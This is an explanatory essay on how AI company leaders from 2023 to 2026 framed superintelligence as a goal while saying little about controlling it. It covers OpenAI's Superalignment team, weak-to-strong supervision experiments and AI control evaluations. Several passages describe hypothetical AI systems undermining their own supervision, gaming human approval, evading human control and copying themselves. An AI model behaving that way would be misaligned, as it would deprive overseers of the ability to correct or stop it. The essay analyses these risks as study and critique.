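# Why AI executives announced superintelligence as a goal while saying little about how to control it

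## What superintelligence and control mean, and how executives spoke of them in 2023

Superintelligence is hypothetical artificial intelligence that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. Since 2024 the heads of several leading AI companies have said they intend to build it. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, did so in posts in 2024 and 2025, and Meta opened a laboratory with the word in its name. Until mid-2026 these executives rarely explained in public how people would control such a system. They had spoken differently in 2023, when OpenAI's leaders in particular tended to mention the goal and the danger together.

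### The terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is the nearer target: AI roughly equal to humans across most tasks. OpenAI defines it as a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Superintelligence lies beyond AGI, though definitions vary. *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), an essay by Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and its then chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, uses the word for systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI". *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a Fortune investigation, described a system smarter than all humans combined. The three OpenAI leaders thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. Such AI would be extraordinary, but somewhat short of a system far better than the best humans at nearly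 everything.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or society intend. Control means people's ability to monitor, correct, restrict or shut down a system, whatever it is trying to do. Either can exist without the other. A company might keep a badly aligned system under control by cutting it off from the internet and checking all its output. A well aligned system might need little control, although its developers would still want a way to check that it was well aligned. Executives and researchers often don't distinguish between the two terms. OpenAI, for example, wrote of "steering or controlling" a superintelligence when it announced a programme on alignment in 2023.

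Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it strictly, as systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI uses a looser definition, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), in which humans lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Under the stricter definition, systems must be capable of undermining human control and have a propensity to do so. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. According to the 2026 report, systems at the time showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at the level that loss of control would require.

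The worry about losing control of AI is much older than the companies building it. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) names Alan Turing among the computer scientists who raised it decades ago. Loss of control is a different danger from concentration of power, in which a few people, companies or states command powerful AI. A superintelligence that obeyed its owners perfectly would remove the danger of losing control, but it might well make concentration of power worse.

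### Why a superintelligence would be hard to supervise

In 2023 developers steered their chatbots mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare a model's answers and mark the one they prefer. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The method depends on the people who compare the answers being able to tell a good one from a bad one.

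People often could not reliably judge the work of a system that outthinks them. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a paper by OpenAI researchers, gives the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. A human reviewer could not reliably tell whether the code does what the user asked, whether it is safe to run, or whether the assistant is answering questions about it honestly. The reviewer would then be rating how good the work looks, and training on such ratings could teach the system to produce whatever a human would approve of. This could happen even if the system were not hostile, as long as it was capable enough that its supervisors could not check its work.

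There are two hopes for avoiding this conclusion. The first is that checking work is often easier than doing it, so people might be able to supervise work they could never produce, especially if other AI systems criticise it or break it into smaller pieces. Researchers call this scalable oversight. The second is that a capable model already understands well what its users mean, so even flawed supervision would be enough to bring that understanding out. OpenAI's researchers pursued both ideas, but the company did not claim in 2023 that either had succeeded. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI's announcement of a new research team, stated that the company's current alignment techniques "will not scale to superintelligence", and added in a footnote that future models might learn to detect and undermine their own supervision during training.

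### The statements of May 2023

In *Governance of superintelligence*, published on 22 May 2023, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that superintelligence would be more powerful than any technology humanity had faced, and that the possibility of "existential risk" meant that people could not just react to problems as they arose. They proposed that the leading developers coordinate, perhaps by merging their efforts into a project set up by governments, or by agreeing to limit how fast the capability of the most advanced AI could grow each year. They also proposed an international authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to inspect and audit any effort above a certain threshold of capability or computing power, and to restrict its deployment where necessary. Less capable models would be exempt from these requirements.

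The essay said much less about the technical side. It had only two sentences on the ability to make a superintelligence safe, which the three men called an "open research question" that OpenAI and others were working hard on. Even at its most forthcoming, OpenAI's leadership had no method of control to present. It admitted that the method was missing and listed institutions that might keep things stable in the meantime.

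They also gave two reasons for building the technology anyway. They expected it to lead to a far better world, with astonishing economic growth, and they thought that stopping it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult". They argued that because the cost of building superintelligence falls every year while the number of builders rises, a halt would need something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might fail. This second reason is open to challenge, because the essay's own proposal for an inspectorate that tracks computing power worldwide would already create a good part of such a regime. Brockman took the same message to a business audience that month, at a conference that Goldman Sachs co-hosted in San Francisco. Goldman Sachs' *OpenAI co-founder says international cooperation is needed as we move toward ‘superintelligence’* (2023) reports that he urged people to think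 about superintelligence as the "logical conclusion" of the work on general intelligence.

Eight days after the essay, on 30 May, a much wider group signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories listed in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) included Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, as well as executives from Microsoft and Google. Meta's leaders had not signed. In its preamble to the *Statement on AI Risk*, the center explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a succinct text might help. The sentence did not mention superintelligence or control, and someone who feared terrorists with AI-designed viruses could sign it as readily as someone who feared runaway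 machines. It is good evidence that the heads of three leading laboratories would publicly link their own field with extinction, but no evidence that they agreed on how extinction might happen or what their companies should do to prevent it.

### The Superalignment team

OpenAI was more concrete on 5 July 2023, when it announced a team led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. Leike gave the deadline as mid-2027 in an interview that month, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). The company wrote that superintelligence could arrive within the decade and could lead to "the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction", and that OpenAI did not yet have a way to stop such a system from going rogue. The team planned to build a roughly human-level AI alignment researcher and have many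 copies of it do much of the work. OpenAI said that solving the problem would include convincing the machine learning and safety community that it had been solved.

The announcement is mostly remembered for promising 20 percent of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then, over the next four years. In *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called this "a real and meaningful commitment" but was deeply sceptical of the plan, which seemed to make the hard parts of the problem harder.

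The team's first paper came out in December. Researchers could not observe people supervising a superintelligence, so Burns and colleagues studied a stand-in, a weak model supervising a strong one. The usual shorthand, that GPT-2 supervised GPT-4, is slightly off. The supervisor was a small relative of GPT-4 that performed at about the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's model of 2019. The researchers first trained this small model on correct answers and let it label fresh examples, mistakes included. They trained GPT-4 on those labels. Then they trained GPT-4 separately on correct answers, to find out how well it could do with perfect supervision, and compared the three scores:

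performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor gets 60 percent of answers right, the ceiling is 90 percent and the student reaches 75 percent, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that copied its supervisor's errors would recover none of it.

Students almost always beat their supervisors. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap, but only about a quarter when they learned from the smallest supervisor. The researchers then changed the training objective to reinforce the student's confidence in its own predictions, even when they differed from the supervisor's labels, and recovery with the smallest supervisor rose to nearly 80 percent. Results on chess puzzles were mixed. Recovery was close to zero with the smallest supervisors, but it improved when the researchers passed the supervision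 up through models of intermediate size.

The results were weakest for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the task closest to real alignment work. Students typically recovered about 10 percent of the gap on that task and almost never more than 20 percent. Burns and colleagues concluded that human feedback alone would probably scale poorly to superhuman models. They also listed reasons why the real problem could be harder than their version of it. GPT-4 had learned from text by humans who were already competent at these tasks, whereas superhuman knowledge might be harder to draw out. A future model might also find it easier to imitate human errors than GPT-4 found it to imitate those of a small model. The experiment measured only accuracy, so it did not test what happens when a student deliberately works against its supervisor. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong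 Generalization* (2025), a later theoretical paper, traced the method's main limits to the quality of the weak supervisor and to the training objective.

OpenAI presented the results as promising and offered $10 million in grants for outside research. But in its summary for general readers, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), the company acknowledged, "We still do not know how to reliably steer and control superhuman AI systems."

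By then the team had lost its protector, Sutskever. In November 2023 he had voted with OpenAI's board to dismiss Altman, whom the board took back after the staff rebelled. According to Kahn's sources, Sutskever never returned to work and had no further part in directing the team. Quartz reported that he and Leike both resigned on 14 May 2024. Sutskever left a friendly note expressing confidence that OpenAI would build AGI that is "both safe and beneficial", as Fortune (2024) reported. Leike's statement, reprinted by Fast Company Middle East, instead described a long disagreement with the leadership over the company's core priorities and an urgent need to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* also quotes him as saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and reports his complaint that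 the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

OpenAI closed the team that week and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. The company said that spreading them across its research would help it reach its safety goals (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Dissolves ‘Superalignment Team,’ Distributes AI Safety Efforts Across Organization*). Cofounder John Schulman took over research on the risks of more powerful models (Gizmodo, *OpenAI reportedly dissolves its existential AI risk team*, 2024). He left the company less than three months later (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI is suffering an exodus of senior talent*, 2024).

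Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never received anything close to the 20 percent. Leaders routinely turned down its requests for extra processors. Most of Kahn's sources thought the shortage grew worse after the November crisis, while one said it had existed from the start. All spoke anonymously, some for fear of losing their jobs or their equity, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. The main point is still fairly solid because the sources agree on it.

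It is harder to say whether OpenAI strictly broke its promise, because the promise was vague. One source said that the team never learned whether it meant 20 percent each year, 5 percent a year, or very little at first and most of it in the fourth year. On the last reading, OpenAI would have had to provide almost nothing by the time the team closed, ten months in. The promise also committed the computing power to the problem of superintelligence alignment, to which OpenAI expected many teams to contribute, rather than to this team alone. But a pledge that lets a company do almost nothing for three years is weak, and the people it was meant to supply did not feel that OpenAI had kept it.

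Altman and Brockman answered Leike on Saturday, 18 May. Their full statement, in Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns*, is courteous and far from empty. They conceded that the future would be harder than the past, named scalable oversight among the hard problems still to solve, and accepted that meeting their safety bar might delay releases. They pointed to the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's safety framework, meaning a published policy that ties levels of capability to required safeguards. (The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which the company disputes, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*.)

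The statement does not use the word superintelligence or mention the team, the four-year aim or the 20 percent. Altman and Brockman took credit for calling early for international governance of AGI, although their essay a year earlier had been about systems well beyond AGI. They wrote that there was "no proven playbook" for the path ahead and that empirical understanding would help show the way. Kahn read this as a shift in emphasis from theoretical work on making much more powerful models safe to testing the models under development.

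OpenAI had now closed the only team it had created specifically to control a superintelligence, and its leaders had replied to their sharpest internal critic without using the word "superintelligence". They soon used the word again to describe an ambition, but took longer to discuss control explicitly. In September 2026, *An Alien Mind*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), called for stronger safeguards and international coordination. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in November Altman and Brockman asked AI laboratories to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets. Any explanation of why OpenAI's leaders said more about the goal and less about control in the years in between must also explain why they later returned to the subject of control.

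## What the announcements of 2024 to mid-2026 said about control

After May 2024, AI executives began using the word superintelligence again, first in forecasts and then to describe their companies' purpose. Four questions help sort what they wrote about control. Did they claim superintelligence as a goal, or only predict it? Did they name loss of control, as distinct from risk in general? Did they explain how people would keep control? Did they state a stopping condition, meaning a circumstance in which the company would not build, train or release a system?

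Nearly every executive mentioned risk or safety somewhere, and several named loss of control, but they said little about methods of control and almost nothing about firm conditions for stopping development. This pattern fairly closely matches how hard each kind of statement is for an executive to make. Warning of "risks" commits a company to nothing, and naming loss of control adds only a little embarrassment. Explaining a method is harder, because critics can test it. A stopping condition is harder still, because it may one day oblige the company to shelve a product on which it has spent billions of dollars.

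A blog post is short and should not be expected to include an engineering plan. It is fairer to compare what its authors wrote about control with what they wrote about other subjects in the same post.

### Altman's posts, September 2024 to February 2025

Altman (2024) wrote in *The Intelligence Age*, an essay on his website, that superintelligence was possible "in a few thousand days" and that he was confident people would get there even if it took longer. Two to three thousand days would end between early 2030 and the end of 2032, roughly in line with the ten years that he, Brockman and Sutskever had mentioned in 2023. He wrote of what "we" would have, apparently meaning humanity, and did not mention OpenAI. This was a forecast, and the press treated it as one. Morris (2024) led with the date in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*.

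Altman was confident because deep learning had worked and kept improving predictably as developers added computing power and data. He granted that many details remained to be worked out, but thought it "a mistake to get distracted by any particular challenge", because people would solve the remaining problems. He did not say whether controlling a superintelligence was one of those problems, and the essay does not contain the words safety, alignment or control.

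He did write about danger, calling the challenges "extremely high-stakes" and saying people owed it to themselves to figure out how to navigate the risks. But he gave only two specific examples. One was a shortage of chips and energy, which could make AI a resource that countries fight over and a tool mostly for the rich. The other was upheaval in the labour market. The remedy for the shortage is to build more AI infrastructure, and he expected people to adapt to the upheaval. Neither example involves an AI system doing something its makers did not want. He also expected AI systems to become good enough to help build their successors, and presented this purely as a benefit.

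*Reflections*, from January 2025, turned the forecast into a goal. Altman wrote that OpenAI was now confident "we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it", and that it was beginning to turn its aim beyond that, to "superintelligence in the true sense of the word". He did not claim that OpenAI knew how to build a superintelligence, though people who quote the post often conflate the two statements. He also made no claim about controlling one.

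The post that announced the new goal also contains a safety method. Altman wrote that the best way to make an AI system safe is to release it gradually, give society time to adapt, learn from experience and keep making it safer. OpenAI had practised this approach, called iterative deployment, for years. He also wanted the company to lead the world in safety and alignment research, guided by feedback from real uses.

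In *Reflections*, Altman never connected gradual release to superintelligence. The passage on gradual release comes two paragraphs before the one on superintelligence and concerns AI systems in general. In the superintelligence passage, he wrote about scientific discovery and abundance, then about a need "to act with great care". Eighteen months earlier, OpenAI had founded a team on the premise that its existing alignment techniques would not scale to superintelligence. Altman did not mention that premise or say whether OpenAI had since changed its mind.

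Altman wrote at length about his own dismissal in November 2023, which he called "a big failure of governance by well-meaning people", himself included. He attributed departures from the company to growth, saying that teams turn over as they scale and interests diverge. That may well explain many of the departures, but it doesn't explain that of Leike, who had said publicly that he left over safety and the company's priorities.

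A month later, Altman returned to the subject of AGI in *Three Observations*. He argued that a model's intelligence grows roughly with the logarithm of the resources spent on it, that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year, and that the social and economic value of intelligence grows faster than exponentially as intelligence increases. He concluded that there was no reason for investment to slow in the near future.

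Altman wrote about control in this post in two other senses. He expected OpenAI to give people more control over the technology, including by open-sourcing more of it, and he worried about authoritarian governments using AI to control their populations, which is a form of concentration of power. He also predicted unpopular "major decisions and limitations related to AGI safety" but did not say what these might be, and added that the general direction should be towards individual empowerment.

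In the post, Altman asked readers to imagine an AI software engineer with the skill of a fairly junior colleague, surprisingly bad at some things and in need of much human supervision. He then asked them to imagine a million such engineers, and similar agents in every other field of knowledge work. He went on to compare AI with the transistor without saying who would supervise the million engineers.

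### The Gentle Singularity, counted

In June 2025 Altman published *The Gentle Singularity*, his fullest statement of the goal. He declared that "the takeoff has started", that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence, and that OpenAI was a "superintelligence research company" before anything else. The whole text is public and fairly short, so readers can count how much of it deals with safety.

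About 100 of the post's roughly 1,740 words concern safety, a little under 6 percent. Early on, Altman warns in 18 words that a small misalignment, multiplied by hundreds of millions of users, can do a great deal of harm. Near the end, he grants in 11 words that "we do need to solve the safety issues, technically and societally". The other 71 words are the first item in a two-step plan. That item begins "Solve the alignment problem", but 43 of its words are an aside about social media feeds. Without that aside, 57 words concern safety, about 3 percent of the post, compared with 56 words on how much electricity and water a ChatGPT query uses.

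A more generous count would include the plan's next step, which is to make superintelligence cheap and widely available without letting any person, company or country hold too much of it. Altman also wanted society to set broad bounds on its use. These are safety matters in a wide sense, though mostly about concentration of power. Including all 109 words of that step raises the share to 12 percent. The word "control" does not appear, whichever count is used.

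Word counts are a poor guide to commitment, since a company could bind itself in a single sentence. The 100 words would have been fine if they had contained a method. The missing word doesn't prove much by itself either, because Altman's definition of alignment here is demanding. It requires that developers be able to "robustly guarantee" that AI systems learn and act on what people collectively want over the long term. If they could do that, they would need much less control. But the post doesn't explain how to reach the guarantee, or what people would fall back on if they reached only part of it.

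Altman's plan put alignment first and distribution second. A sympathetic reader could take this to mean that nobody should make superintelligence cheap and available to everyone until developers have solved alignment. But Altman said only that the plan "might be" the best path, and he did not say what OpenAI would do if solving alignment took much longer than developing its products. The order also restricts only distribution, so a company could train a misaligned superintelligence and use it internally without departing from the plan.

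His illustration leaves out the hardest part of the problem, which is keeping control of the system. He wrote that a social media feed is very good at exploiting its users' short-term preferences at the expense of their long-term ones. That is a good example of misalignment, but the company behind the feed can change the algorithm or switch it off at any time. People worry about superintelligence because its owner might lose that control.

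The passage on recursive self-improvement is the most striking case. Altman wrote that AI tools were already helping researchers build better AI, and called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". He distinguished it from a system that rewrites its own code with no human involved. He also described further loops, in which economic value pays for more data centres and robots build more robots. He wrote that if researchers could do a decade's work in a year or a month, the rate of progress would "obviously be quite different".

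Altman named no safeguard for any of this, and did not say who would check the AI's contributions to its successor or whether people would limit the pace. The omission matters because faster progress leaves less time for supervision. A research team that discovers a problem halfway through a decade of progress has five years to deal with it. If AI compresses the decade into a month, the team has about two weeks. Altman thought that people adapt quickly to almost anything, and that although "some things will go really wrong", society would learn from its mistakes. That is plausible for mistakes that people can still correct, which excludes loss of control in the strict sense.

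In September 2025 he published *Abundant Intelligence*, about a plan to build a factory that could produce a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week. He suggested that with ten gigawatts of computing power, AI might work out how to cure cancer. The post mentions neither safety nor superintelligence.

### OpenAI's company texts, November 2025 to June 2026

The subject of control returned six weeks later in OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), published on 6 November. It described the risks of superintelligent systems as "potentially catastrophic". It added that nobody should deploy such systems without being able to "robustly align and control them", and that this would take more technical work. These two consecutive sentences repeated both halves of the 2023 message.

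The second of those sentences is the clearest stopping condition in any OpenAI announcement of the period. But it covers only deployment, and a superintelligence could become dangerous during training or internal use. OpenAI also did not say what would count as robust control, who would judge it, or what evidence they would need. The sentence begins with "Obviously" and concerns what "no one" should do. OpenAI was stating a rule it thought everyone accepted, which is weaker than announcing a test that its own next model might fail.

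In June, Altman had described an early form of recursive self-improvement as good news about the pace of research. OpenAI now suggested that research on safety and alignment could help the world decide whether "the whole field should slow development" as it came closer to systems capable of improving themselves. The company did not say whether the field should slow down, but it treated the question as a serious one, which Altman's posts had not.

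OpenAI also wanted the leading laboratories to share safety research, find ways to reduce racing between them, and perhaps agree on standards for AI control evaluations, which test whether a developer's safeguards would hold even if a model tried to get around them. It compared the effort to building codes and fire standards. The company wanted minimal new regulation for systems at roughly the level of 2025, and no patchwork of rules from fifty American states. It doubted that ordinary regulation could do much if superintelligence arrived fast, and in that case expected to work with the executive branches of several countries instead.

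In April 2026 OpenAI explicitly named loss of control as a danger in *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, a paper of about 13 pages. Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, attributes it to the company's global affairs team. The paper defines superintelligence as AI that outperforms the smartest humans even when those humans have AI to help them. Its list of dangers, reproduced in Cyber Daily's *OpenAI ponders the risks created by AI* (2026), includes "misaligned systems evading human control" along with job losses, misuse and the concentration of wealth and power. Elsewhere OpenAI warned that systems might "operate beyond meaningful human oversight". *Welcome to the Machine* (Crews, 2026), a libertarian attack on the paper, opens with OpenAI's own sentence about the "loss of alignment or control" over increasingly powerful systems.

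OpenAI's policy proposals mostly concern things other than how to control superintelligence. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI releases policy document focused on financial impacts and risks of AI* (2026) counted more than two dozen proposals, with somewhat over half a dozen about AI safety. The rest ranged from a public wealth fund to the power grid. The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay* describes the safety proposals in detail. OpenAI wanted audits for a small number of companies with the most advanced models, especially models that could help with chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber attacks. Companies would report incidents and near misses to a designated authority, including "concerning internal reasoning" that had done no harm. Auditors would check models for hidden loyalties, in case an insider had trained one to serve a faction.

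OpenAI also proposed "model-containment playbooks" for dangerous systems already outside their developers' control, either because someone has published a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) or because the system has begun to copy itself. Governments and companies would prepare coordinated steps in advance, much as they do for cyberattacks and epidemics. This is the most direct treatment of loss of control in any of the announcements, but it applies only after control has failed. Near-miss reports and audits might help prevent such a failure. But none of the measures includes a method for supervising a system that outthinks its developer's staff, and none of those The Decoder lists would require a developer to stop.

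This is partly because a policy team writing for legislators will naturally say what governments could do and leave research plans to researchers. But the emphasis is still informative. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the web page that introduces the paper, promises ideas to expand opportunity, share prosperity and build resilient institutions as the world moves towards superintelligence. Someone who read only that page would not learn that OpenAI also worried about losing control of superintelligence.

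Later that month Altman wrote about the same future under his own name in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). He wrote that either a handful of companies would hold power by "using and controlling superintelligence", or people would hold it in a decentralised way. He took for granted that somebody would be able to control superintelligence. The danger he put first was concentration of power, in which the companies might have too much of that control. OpenAI's remedy was to give everyone access.

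Further down, though, Altman went beyond anything in his posts of 2024 and 2025. He wrote that OpenAI's safety strategy needed technical work on alignment as well as iterative deployment, and that he expected the behaviour of AI systems to become harder to predict. He also foresaw periods in which OpenAI would have to work with governments and rival developers to make sure that they had sufficiently solved serious alignment or safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". This outlines a condition for stopping the work itself, not only deployment, so it goes further than the sentence of November 2025. But Altman did not say which problems would lead to such a period, or whether OpenAI would pause if the others refused.

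The same document contains a reason to be wary of this. Altman recalled that OpenAI had once hesitated to publish the weights of GPT-2, called this "a misplaced worry", and credited the episode with leading the company to iterative deployment. He was probably right about GPT-2, which is weak by later standards. But his account suggests he concluded that OpenAI's best-known act of caution had been unnecessary.

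By June OpenAI was describing self-improvement as a problem for governments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, quotes OpenAI's proposal for a federal framework, in which the company reported "early signs of recursive self-improvement" in existing systems. OpenAI expected this to intensify competition between developers and between nations, and to create difficulties that existing institutions could not handle. A year earlier Altman had described much the same development without mentioning any difficulties.

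On 8 June, Altman and his chief scientist, Pachocki, wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that powerful systems must remain "safe, aligned with human intent, and subject to human control" (Altman and Pachocki, 2026). They also rejected automating everything, which they thought would be unfulfilling and dangerous. No earlier OpenAI announcement since 2023 had stated the need for human control so simply. Oddly, they wrote of AGI throughout, and promised a "personal AGI" to everyone on Earth, but never used the word superintelligence.

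Altman and Pachocki did offer a method of sorts. They argued that alignment is a hard research problem, so human researchers will need AI systems to test ideas, find mistakes and explore alternatives. Their first goal was an automated AI researcher, and they thought that by March 2028 AI systems might do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research alongside its staff. This is close to the Superalignment team's 2023 plan, except that the new system would work on AI research in general and not only on alignment. They expected such systems to set the pace of progress within a few years, so the systems they were counting on to help with alignment would also shorten the time available for it. They required the automated researcher to stay "steerable" and "accountable" but didn't explain how people would ensure this.

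They repeated OpenAI's old wish for an international organisation that would coordinate the leading developers and make it possible to slow frontier development "when needed", so that safety and alignment could keep pace. They admitted that commercial and national competition is hard to escape, which is a fair argument for acting together. But a slowdown would then depend on a body that nobody had created, and they named no level of capability or failed test that would trigger a slowdown.

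### Speakers who kept safety beside the goal

Two other founders, both former OpenAI researchers, more consistently presented the goal and the danger together. Fortune (2024) reported that Ilya Sutskever launched Safe Superintelligence on 19 June 2024 with Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, formerly of Apple. Sutskever had left OpenAI about a month earlier, and *The Intelligence Age* appeared three months later. The company's only product would be a safe superintelligence, and it would sell nothing before building it.

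Safe Superintelligence called building safe superintelligence the most important technical problem of the time. Its founders planned to advance capabilities as fast as possible "while making sure our safety always remains ahead". Unlike OpenAI's leaders, they also said that ordinary business pressure threatens safety. They argued that they would have no product cycles to distract them and that their business model would insulate both safety and progress from short-term commercial demands.

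The founders' statement says very little about control. It does not name loss of control or say what makes a superintelligence unsafe. The founders planned to achieve safety through "revolutionary engineering and scientific breakthroughs", which implies that the method did not yet exist. Their promise to keep safety ahead of capabilities implies a stopping condition, since the company would have to slow down whenever safety fell behind, but they gave no way to tell when that had happened. The word "aligned" appears once, describing the company's team, investors and business model. Sutskever's company deserves credit for raising the safety problem whenever it mentioned the goal, but it told readers no more than Altman did about its method or when it would stop.

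Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote at much greater length. He avoided the word superintelligence and preferred "powerful AI", which he defined in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. *The Adolescence of Technology* repeated the definition in January 2026. He meant a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels, and has every tool that a person has when working remotely. This is a little short of superintelligence in the strict sense, which requires a system to surpass the best humans by far. Other people often ignore the difference. Lockwood's collection of predictions, for example, lists Amodei as expecting superintelligence "as early as 2026".

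Amodei's first essay is about benefits, and he explained at the start why he and his company usually talked about risks. It contains almost as little about control as Altman's posts. The second essay is about the risks, starting with AI systems that act against their makers' wishes. Amodei discussed several partial defences: training models on written principles, studying their inner workings, monitoring them in use, and passing laws that make companies disclose what they find. He did not give a condition under which development should stop, and he thought that halting the technology altogether was unworkable.

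Amodei's second essay makes it harder to explain other executives' near silence about control as a result of their job. He ran a company that competed with OpenAI for the same engineers and much of the same capital, yet he published a long account of how people might lose control of the AI he was building. He could do so partly because Anthropic had built its reputation on safety. But he did not say under what conditions Anthropic would stop building it.

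### The answers side by side

The comparison also includes Meta and Microsoft, which each added an adjective to "superintelligence". Mark Zuckerberg promised "personal" superintelligence in a July 2025 letter. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* notes that he, like Altman, has predicted superintelligence within years. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, proposed a "humanist" superintelligence in November 2025.

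| Text | Superintelligence as a goal? | Names loss of control? | How would people keep control? | Stopping condition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence, June 2024 | Yes, its only goal | No, but promises safety | Unspecified breakthroughs | Implied: safety stays ahead |
| Altman, *The Intelligence Age*, September 2024 | Forecast only | No | No answer | None |
| Amodei, *Machines of Loving Grace*, October 2024 | "Powerful AI", a lower bar | Risks in general | No answer | None |
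| Altman, *Reflections*, January 2025 | Yes | No | Gradual release, for AI in general | None |
| Altman, *The Gentle Singularity*, June 2025 | Yes | No, but names misalignment | Solve alignment first; no method | None |
| Meta, Zuckerberg's letter, July 2025 | Yes, "personal" | No | No answer | None |
| OpenAI, November 2025 | Not restated | Nearly: requires control | Research, shared control tests | Yes, for deployment |
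| Microsoft, Suleyman's essay, November 2025 | Yes, "humanist" | Yes | Narrow uses, limited autonomy | Partial: no unbounded systems |
| Amodei, *The Adolescence of Technology*, January 2026 | "Powerful AI", a lower bar | Yes | Several partial defences | None |
| OpenAI's policy paper, April 2026 | Describes a transition under way | Yes | Audits, reports, containment | None reported |
| Altman, *Our principles*, April 2026 | Assumes it will exist | No, but names alignment problems | Gradual release, alignment research | In outline, with no trigger |
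| Altman and Pachocki, June 2026 | AGI only | Nearly: requires human control | AI researchers help with alignment | Slowing "when needed" |

Only *The Intelligence Age* leaves out safety and alignment altogether, so the common charge that executives ignored safety is too strong. It is fairer to say that they seldom explained how they would keep control and hardly ever said what would make them stop. Even the exceptions in the last column are so vague that an outsider could not easily tell whether a company had broken its commitment.

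The table also shows that Altman wrote little or nothing about control in the posts on his personal site, while the texts on OpenAI's site cover it more. Perhaps he wrote more freely about the upside when he wrote for himself, and the company took more care when it addressed governments. But the personal posts are also earlier, so the difference could equally have arisen because AI systems grew more capable in between and began to speed up AI research. The twelve written texts aren't enough to separate these explanations. They also don't show how often executives talked about control in interviews, testimony or private meetings, where a questioner might have pressed them on it.

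OpenAI's quiet period on controlling superintelligence lasted a little over thirteen months. It began by 23 September 2024, with *The Intelligence Age*, and ended on 6 November 2025, when the company again wrote about controlling superintelligent systems. Critics were most puzzled that OpenAI declared superintelligence as its own aim without mentioning how to control it, but this lasted only about ten of those months, from January 2025. These dates apply to OpenAI's announcements, not its safety documents. They do not describe the whole industry either, since Sutskever had tied safety to the goal before the period began and Amodei wrote about loss of control soon after it ended.

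OpenAI took longer to say when it would stop. From November 2025 to June 2026, the conditions its leaders proposed applied only to deployment, did not specify what would trigger them, or depended on an international body. In September 2026, Altman told Axios (2026) that the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody". OpenAI then promised, in a policy statement on safeguards for its Astra model, to "slow or stop the development or deployment" of systems that it could not sufficiently safeguard.

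## Redefining superintelligence as a personal tool

An executive can announce superintelligence without discussing how to control it by redefining the word. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders used it for systems that would outthink their makers, which raised the problem of control. But a speaker can also use it for an assistant that works for one person and pursues that person's goals. By this description, the assistant already does what its user wants, so the main remaining danger is that somebody else will have a better one, or that a single company or government will have the only one. "Control" then comes to mean who owns or directs the technology, and the earlier question of whether anyone could correct the system or shut it down disappears from the discussion unanswered.

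This can happen without anyone being dishonest. A system that outthinks its makers could also be somebody's assistant, and it matters a great deal who owns it. But calling the system "personal" only describes whom it should serve, and is no reason to believe that it will serve them.

### Zuckerberg's letter of July 2025

The clearest example is Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter of about 615 words that Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, published on 30 July 2025. Meta was then spending heavily to hire researchers for its new laboratory. Zuckerberg began by writing that Meta had started to see "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves" and that superintelligence was now in sight. He then called it an open question what people would direct superintelligence towards, which presupposes that they will be able to direct it.

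He answered that everyone should have a personal superintelligence that knew them deeply and helped them reach their goals, create things, be better friends and become the people they aspired to be. Glasses that could see and hear what the wearer sees and hears would become people's main computers. He contrasted this with others in the industry, whom he did not name, who he claimed wanted to direct superintelligence centrally, automate all valuable work and leave humanity living on "a dole of its output". VentureBeat's *Mark Zuckerberg says developing superintelligence is now in sight* suggested that his vision and Altman's were more alike than opposed. But in June Altman had said alignment should be solved before superintelligence was widely distributed, while Zuckerberg did not mention alignment.

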